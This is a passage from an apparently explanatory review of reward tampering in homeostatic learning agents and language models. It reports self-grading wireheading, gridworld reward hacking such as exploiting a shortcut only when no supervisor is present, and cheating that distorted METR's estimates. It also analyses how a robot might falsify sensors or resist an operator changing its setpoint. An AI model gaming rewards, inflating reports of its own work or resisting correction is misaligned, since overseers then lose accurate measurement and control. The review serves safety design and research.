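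Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest room. Agents that learned only from the reward at the goal never found it, while agents with added curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and let the agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

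The channel-changing action also defeats a common remedy, which is to base curiosity only on things the agent can affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this remedy protects an agent from a television that changes by itself, but not from one the agent controls with a remote. In a later test in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents carried the television with them and could watch it at any time. Only one of the curiosity methods did better than an agent without curiosity, scoring 0.9 against 0.85.

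Changing channels is a form of farming, because the images are unpredictable and the agent's measurements are correct. It also gives unlimited reward, so the agent may get more reward from the television than from the maze. In Metoyer's puzzles, solving always gave more reward, but the agents still did not learn to solve them.

### Language models that grade themselves

Self-grading is a simpler kind of tampering, and it does increase reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score for the model's answers. In the second, the model also graded its own answers, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the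 model's own grade was the reward.

The self-rewarding models quickly learned to give themselves high grades. When Llama summarised articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score on a standard measure of summary quality stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, reward and score were both about 0.20. On average, self-rewarding models overrated their summaries by about 0.92. Models whose grades had no effect on reward still overrated theirs by about 0.55, so roughly 0.37 of the gap came from the link between grade and reward.

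The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models' expected grade for honest work is lower on ambiguous tasks, so a guaranteed top grade is relatively more attractive.

Their mathematical argument shows why a model gets a higher return by grading itself than by working honestly. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step and honest work earns at most 0.2. With a discount factor of γ, a model that always gives itself the top grade has a return of 1/(1 − γ). A model that does one honest step first gets at most 0.2 + γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 0.8 less. Every honest step has this same loss, measured from that step, whatever the value of γ.

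In the experiment, though, each model wrote an answer and then graded it, and the reward depended only on the grade. The models therefore did not have to choose between working and cheating, and had no incentive to answer well or badly. This may explain why Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting read this result as a sign that capable models can treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. They acknowledge that the models and tasks were small, and that larger models might refrain from inflating their grades or do so more subtly.

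A homeostatic reward would cap the gain from self-grading. Metoyer speculates, without data, that a signal a language model could fill by itself might still crowd out a rare task reward during training.

### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments published in 2017. Some of these environments track both an *observed reward*, which the agent receives, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted.

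In the environment closest to sensor tampering, the agent has to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, earned an observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden reward of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it apparently gained nothing from the false appearance. The models had no training on the task, and their instructions listed the available actions but not the goal. The gap between GPT-5-mini's two rewards therefore shows that a capable model can end up with false observations, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to get them.

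Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward in four other environments. In one, a boat earns reward for passing arrows on a circular track, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The trained models instead farmed the reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned them little more observed reward, since a larger model that did so without this training earned only about 24.

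In another environment, the agent can take a shortcut and is penalized for it only when a supervisor is present. Models of every size learned to use the shortcut and earned more observed reward than hidden reward, though the largest ended with a smaller gap. Metoyer points out that, unlike in the MiniGrid puzzles, the shortcut earns the agent more of the reward that trains it.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. They credited individual steps instead of whole episodes, showed the models ten past steps instead of two, and told them to explore, which only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for random choices made no difference where the models had been exploiting the reward, and a bonus ten times larger made their output incoherent.

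Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models settle on a nearby reward before trying anything else because they can already read the grid well enough to find it at once. Metoyer's agents had the opposite problem. They began with no skills and kept acting almost at random. More randomness would not obviously help either group.

Exploits of this kind also make it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

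## Design choices that make tampering harder or easier

Metoyer's agents could reduce all their needs to zero at any moment, in one step and without penalty. A designer can change those conditions, as well as the reward, the setpoints and the sensors. Researchers have proposed several of these changes as ways to make AI safer in general, but in most of the supporting experiments the agent had no way to tamper.

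### Goals that an agent can satisfy

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Pihlakas argues for goals with a limit, like most biological needs. An agent that wants 100 paperclips can stop at 100, whereas one that always gains from another paperclip has a reason to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Limiting what an agent can gain also reduces its incentive to take extreme action or exploit a flawed measure.

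Limiting an agent's goal does not always limit its effort. An agent whose goal is to make 100 paperclips may be only 99 percent sure that it has made them, so it can still gain by counting again or guarding the bin. If the designer penalizes effort, the agent might run a copy of itself without the penalty. Defenders of bounded goals reply that if an agent had several other needs, such projects would take too much effort away from them.

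With a setpoint of 80 percent, the cleaning robot has a drive of 64 when its battery is flat. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone will unplug the charger and let the battery run flat, preventing this is worth at most 0.64. The robot therefore has little reason to barricade the charger, but it has as much reason as before to alter its gauge, because a false reading of 80 percent completely satisfies a bounded goal.

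Pihlakas built eight small test environments to see whether agents could pursue goals of this kind. An agent moves around a room of five by five tiles, and in some environments it loses points whenever its food or water level is too low or too high. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, each with three network designs, for about a million steps per run. The table compares the best of these agents with one that acts at random, a set of hand-written rules, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024.

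| Task | Random | Best trained learner | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best learner collected food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did no better than chance when it had to keep its food level in range. Keeping the room's layout the same during training and testing raised the best score on the in-range task only to −72.91. Simple rules solve this task, so the goal is not difficult. The average scores do not show whether the learners starved or overate. Pihlakas could afford only one trial of GPT-4o-mini per task.

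Pihlakas writes that *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a reward but not its purpose, "should not be possible" in these environments. That may be true of farming, but the results provide no evidence about sensor tampering, because the agent receives an accurate reading of its body's food level and Pihlakas describes no action that would let it change the reading.

### Several needs at once

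A designer can also give an agent several needs and make the penalty for each one grow faster as its gap widens. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of both food and water, and its drive is the sum of the squared gaps. The first unit of either reduces the drive by 7. Once the agent is only 1 unit short of food, the next unit of food reduces the drive by 1, while the next unit of water still reduces it by 7, so the agent should switch to water. If the drive were the plain sum of the gaps, every unit would reduce it by 1 until a gap closed, and the agent would have no reason to reduce the larger gap first.

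This is also why farming the key was a poor strategy for Metoyer's agents, whose other two needs stayed high.

Learners have trouble dividing their effort among several needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes an environment in which an agent that stays where one resource is plentiful meets that need while its supplies of the other resources run down. The paper proposes dividing the learner into modules to address this.

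Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found in *BioBlue* that language models have trouble too. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku an internal level that changed by a random amount between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model chose how much to add. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of the gap. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps and saw its rewards as text.

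Both models mostly kept the level near its target when there was only one need. With two independent needs, they often began well and then drove one of the levels far too high. In one run, starting at step 31, GPT-4o-mini increased the amount it added by 5 units at nearly every step, until it was adding 325 at once. That need finished 10,978 above its target, while the other stayed close to its own. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for excess.

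Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, but did not test this. In an online summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually do not recover after such a change in behaviour. Both models are now old, and the researchers did not train them on the reward, so newer or trained models might behave differently. Still, the runs show that a reward with a steep penalty for excess does not protect an agent that fails to respond to it. The models could affect their readings only by consuming, so the runs did not test tampering.

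Giving an agent several needs does not protect against tampering if one act resets every reading, as it did in Metoyer's puzzles. The squared gaps then all fall to zero together, and the agent never has to choose between needs. Metoyer did not test a reset that worked on only one need, but according to the reward formula, the agent should earn much less reward with one. Drive starts at 0.75 in these puzzles. If the agent held one need at zero and ignored the other two, each of those would rise to its maximum of 1, and the final drive would be 2. The agent's total reward would be 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, compared with 0.75 if it could reset all three.

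Storing an agent's internal readings separately gives some protection, because no single fault or command can then alter them all. But the agent may still neglect a need whose reading it has falsified. If a robot changes only its battery gauge to read full, its drive no longer reflects the low charge, and the squared penalties lead it to put all its effort into its other needs.

### Setpoints that someone can move

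A designer can fix the robot's setpoint at 80 percent or let an operator adjust it, for example to 20 percent before the robot goes into storage. Animals show how useful such adjustments could be. In one experiment, animals that had only known very salty water as unpleasant sought it out the first time they were short of salt, without having to learn by trial and error that it had become valuable.

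Some AI researchers see the hypothalamus as evidence that simple control loops can steer a powerful learner without retraining it. The hypothalamus is small and its loops are ancient, but they redirect the behaviour of the whole animal. A similar loop around an AI system might reduce the weight of a goal the system was pursuing too hard, or make the system more cautious when it was unsure what its goal should be.

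The formula for homeostatic reward shows how such a lever could work. If an action moves a level from h to h′ and drive is the square of the gap, the reward is

r = 2h∗ × (h′ − h) + (h² − h′²)

The setpoint h∗ appears only as a multiplier. An agent can therefore learn two separate values, V₁ for the expected changes in h and V₂ for the expected falls in h², and combine them for any setpoint:

V = 2h∗ × V₁ + V₂

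Suppose the robot considers recharging from 20 to 80 percent. In tens of percentage points, h′ − h is 6 and h² − h′² is 4 − 64 = −60. With a setpoint of 8, the reward is 2 × 8 × 6 − 60 = 36. If the operator lowers the setpoint to 2, the reward becomes 2 × 2 × 6 − 60 = −36, and the robot stops recharging without any new training. The combined value is exact only while the robot's behaviour stays the same. A new setpoint changes that behaviour, so the values the robot learned earlier gradually become less accurate.

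Anyone or anything else with access to the setpoint can change it too. In Keramati and colleagues' account of addiction, each dose of cocaine raises the setpoint, and the animal then pursues the higher target as competently as it pursued the old one. An attacker who set the robot's target to zero would leave it with accurate sensors but no drive to recharge.

The agent may also have an incentive to change the setpoint, or to stop the operator from changing it. Suppose the robot's charge is 20 and the operator is about to lower the setpoint from 80 to 20. Whether the robot has an incentive to allow or resist this depends on how its reward treats the change.

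| Treatment of the change | What the robot expects | Its incentive |
|---|---|---|
| It judges the future by the present setpoint | A lasting drive of 36, because it will no longer recharge | Stop the operator |
| It counts the fall in drive as reward | An immediate reward of 36 | Lower the setpoint itself |
| It ignores the change and rewards only later movements | No immediate reward | Have the setpoint moved back and forth |

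In the last row, the robot can let its battery drain to a setpoint of 20 for a reward of 36, then recharge to a setpoint of 80 for another 36. It can repeat this as often as the setpoint moves, so the cap fails again. A robot that planned as if its setpoint would never change would have none of these incentives. Everitt and colleagues described a similar design for an agent's model of the world, but it works only if the agent actually ignores such changes when planning.

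Pihlakas plans an environment in which some agents can change the objectives of others, and the others can obstruct or trigger the change. This would test the problem directly.

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a different type of controller, a program that monitors a language model for escalating hostility, flattery and repetition, and adjusts how the model responds. The controller receives only three numbers, for intensity, valence (how positive or negative the exchange is) and repetition. It never reads text, so a user cannot give it instructions. Sharma evaluated it with four recent language models but notes that this isolation is "not yet adversarially tested". If the numbers depend on what the user or model writes, either could still influence the controller by changing those numbers.

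### A second opinion on the battery

A designer can give the robot other sensors besides its gauge. Engineers commonly combine several measurements of the same quantity (*sensor fusion*) and compare them to detect faults. How much the robot can gain by altering one sensor depends on how the program combines the readings. If three sensors all read 20 and the robot changes one of them to 80, the mean rises to 40, but the median stays at 20.

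| Rule for combining the sensors | Combined reading | Reward for altering one | Reward for altering two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Middle value of the three | 20 | 0 | 36 |

Averaging the readings of three sensors reduces the reward a robot can gain by altering one of them, but doesn't eliminate it. Using the middle reading eliminates that gain, but the robot can still get the full reward by altering two sensors.

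Independent sensors rarely fail together by chance. If each of two sensors gives a false reading one time in a thousand, both will do so about one time in a million. This calculation does not apply when an agent chooses which sensors to alter, because if altering one gains it nothing, it has a reason to alter the next as well. Fault detection also relies on disagreement between sensors, and an agent that controls enough of them can make them agree. An extra sensor therefore helps most if the agent cannot reach it.

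A slower measurement can check a faster one. A battery gauge can estimate charge continuously by adding up the current flowing in and out, but small errors accumulate. Measuring the battery's voltage after it has rested is often more reliable, though the robot has to wait for it. Signals from the gut similarly correct an animal's judgement of taste.

How the program uses the slow measurement matters as much as having one. Suppose the robot alters its gauge to read 80, and 100 steps later a measurement that it cannot change shows a charge of 20. As before, the charger is ten steps away and γ is 0.99. Recharging at the start without tampering gives a return of 32.6. The table gives the return from tampering under three rules, ignoring battery drain.

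| What the program does after the slow measurement | The robot's plan | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the reading, then trusts the gauge again | Alters the gauge again after every check | 35.8 |
| Corrects the reading and stops using the gauge | Recharges once the check has exposed the low charge | 34.7 |
| Also recalculates the rewards since the gauge changed | Recharges once the check has exposed the low charge | 11.9 |

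The check is almost useless under the first rule, because the robot's drive reading is high for only one step in every hundred. The second rule limits how long the battery stays low, but cheating still gives the robot slightly more reward than recharging. Only the third rule makes cheating worse than recharging, since it takes back the reward of 36 that the robot got for the false reading.

These figures are calculations for an ideal agent, not experimental results. They also leave out the chance that the robot dies before the slow measurement arrives. The third rule suits training, where a designer can delay the reward until the measurement is ready. A robot that learns while it works would have to store its recent experience and later correct what it had learned from it.

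Among the experiments described earlier, the closest evidence comes from the language models that graded their own work. When their reward came from an external score they could not alter, it matched the quality of their work. This supports using a measurement the agent cannot control, but it does not show how well a delayed check would work against an agent that also controlled a faster one.

### How easily the agent can reach the sensor

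A designer can seal the gauge or make altering it take several steps. This matters most for learners that discover tampering by accident. The robot described earlier picks one of ten actions at random on 5 percent of its moves, so it tries any particular action by accident about once in 200 moves. If altering the gauge takes one action, the robot will do it by accident about 100 times in 20,000 moves of training. If altering the gauge takes three particular actions in a row, the expected number falls to 0.0025.

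Requiring extra steps to alter an agent's battery gauge protects much better against simple learners, which discover tampering by accident, than against agents that can plan. A planning agent that understands the gauge can work out the steps in advance, and altering the gauge in three steps is still quicker than reaching a charger ten steps away. A simple learner could still stumble on a shorter method that the designer overlooked.

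A cheap sensor can be a weak point even without a deliberate reset button. Metoyer cites a 2026 experiment by Hilda Adwubi Osei in which a learner in a simulated cleaning task obtained nearly the maximum reward by gaming such a sensor, but never achieved the real objective.

When an agent gains access to the reset action may also matter. Metoyer's agents pressed reset most early in training. After 200,000 of the two million steps, with normalization, the median agent pressed it on 25 percent of steps when its needs grew slowly and 71 percent when they grew quickly. Both shares later fell by more than half. A designer could withhold the action until an agent had learned to solve the puzzle, so that it could compare resetting with a strategy that worked. Metoyer did not try this, and an agent might abandon the puzzle as soon as it could reset.

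Penalizing tampering has the best experimental support, since a penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in Metoyer's puzzle. In the simplified puzzle, the penalty needed to deter an ideal agent rose from 0.011 to 0.035 when needs grew four times as fast, because each reset then relieved more. A designer who makes needs grow quickly to keep an agent busy therefore has to penalize tampering more heavily.

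Metoyer could apply this penalty because every reset used the same known action. If a robot finds an unexpected bug that makes its gauge read 80, the program has no known action to penalise. A designer who could recognise every act of tampering could often block it instead of penalising it.

An agent's body can make neglecting a need harmful even when tampering goes undetected. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes agents with a vulnerable body, in which a neglected need makes it harder for the agent to meet its needs at all. If the robot also earns 0.2 per step for cleaning, and a low battery halves its speed, it loses 0.1 per step while the battery is low. The discounted loss is about 10, which is more than the 3.4 it gains by altering its gauge instead of recharging. However, the robot can do even better by altering the gauge and then recharging,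 so vulnerability gives it a reason to look after its battery but no reason to leave the gauge alone. Even then, it will only look after the battery for this reason if it has learned that a low battery, and not the gauge reading, slows it down.
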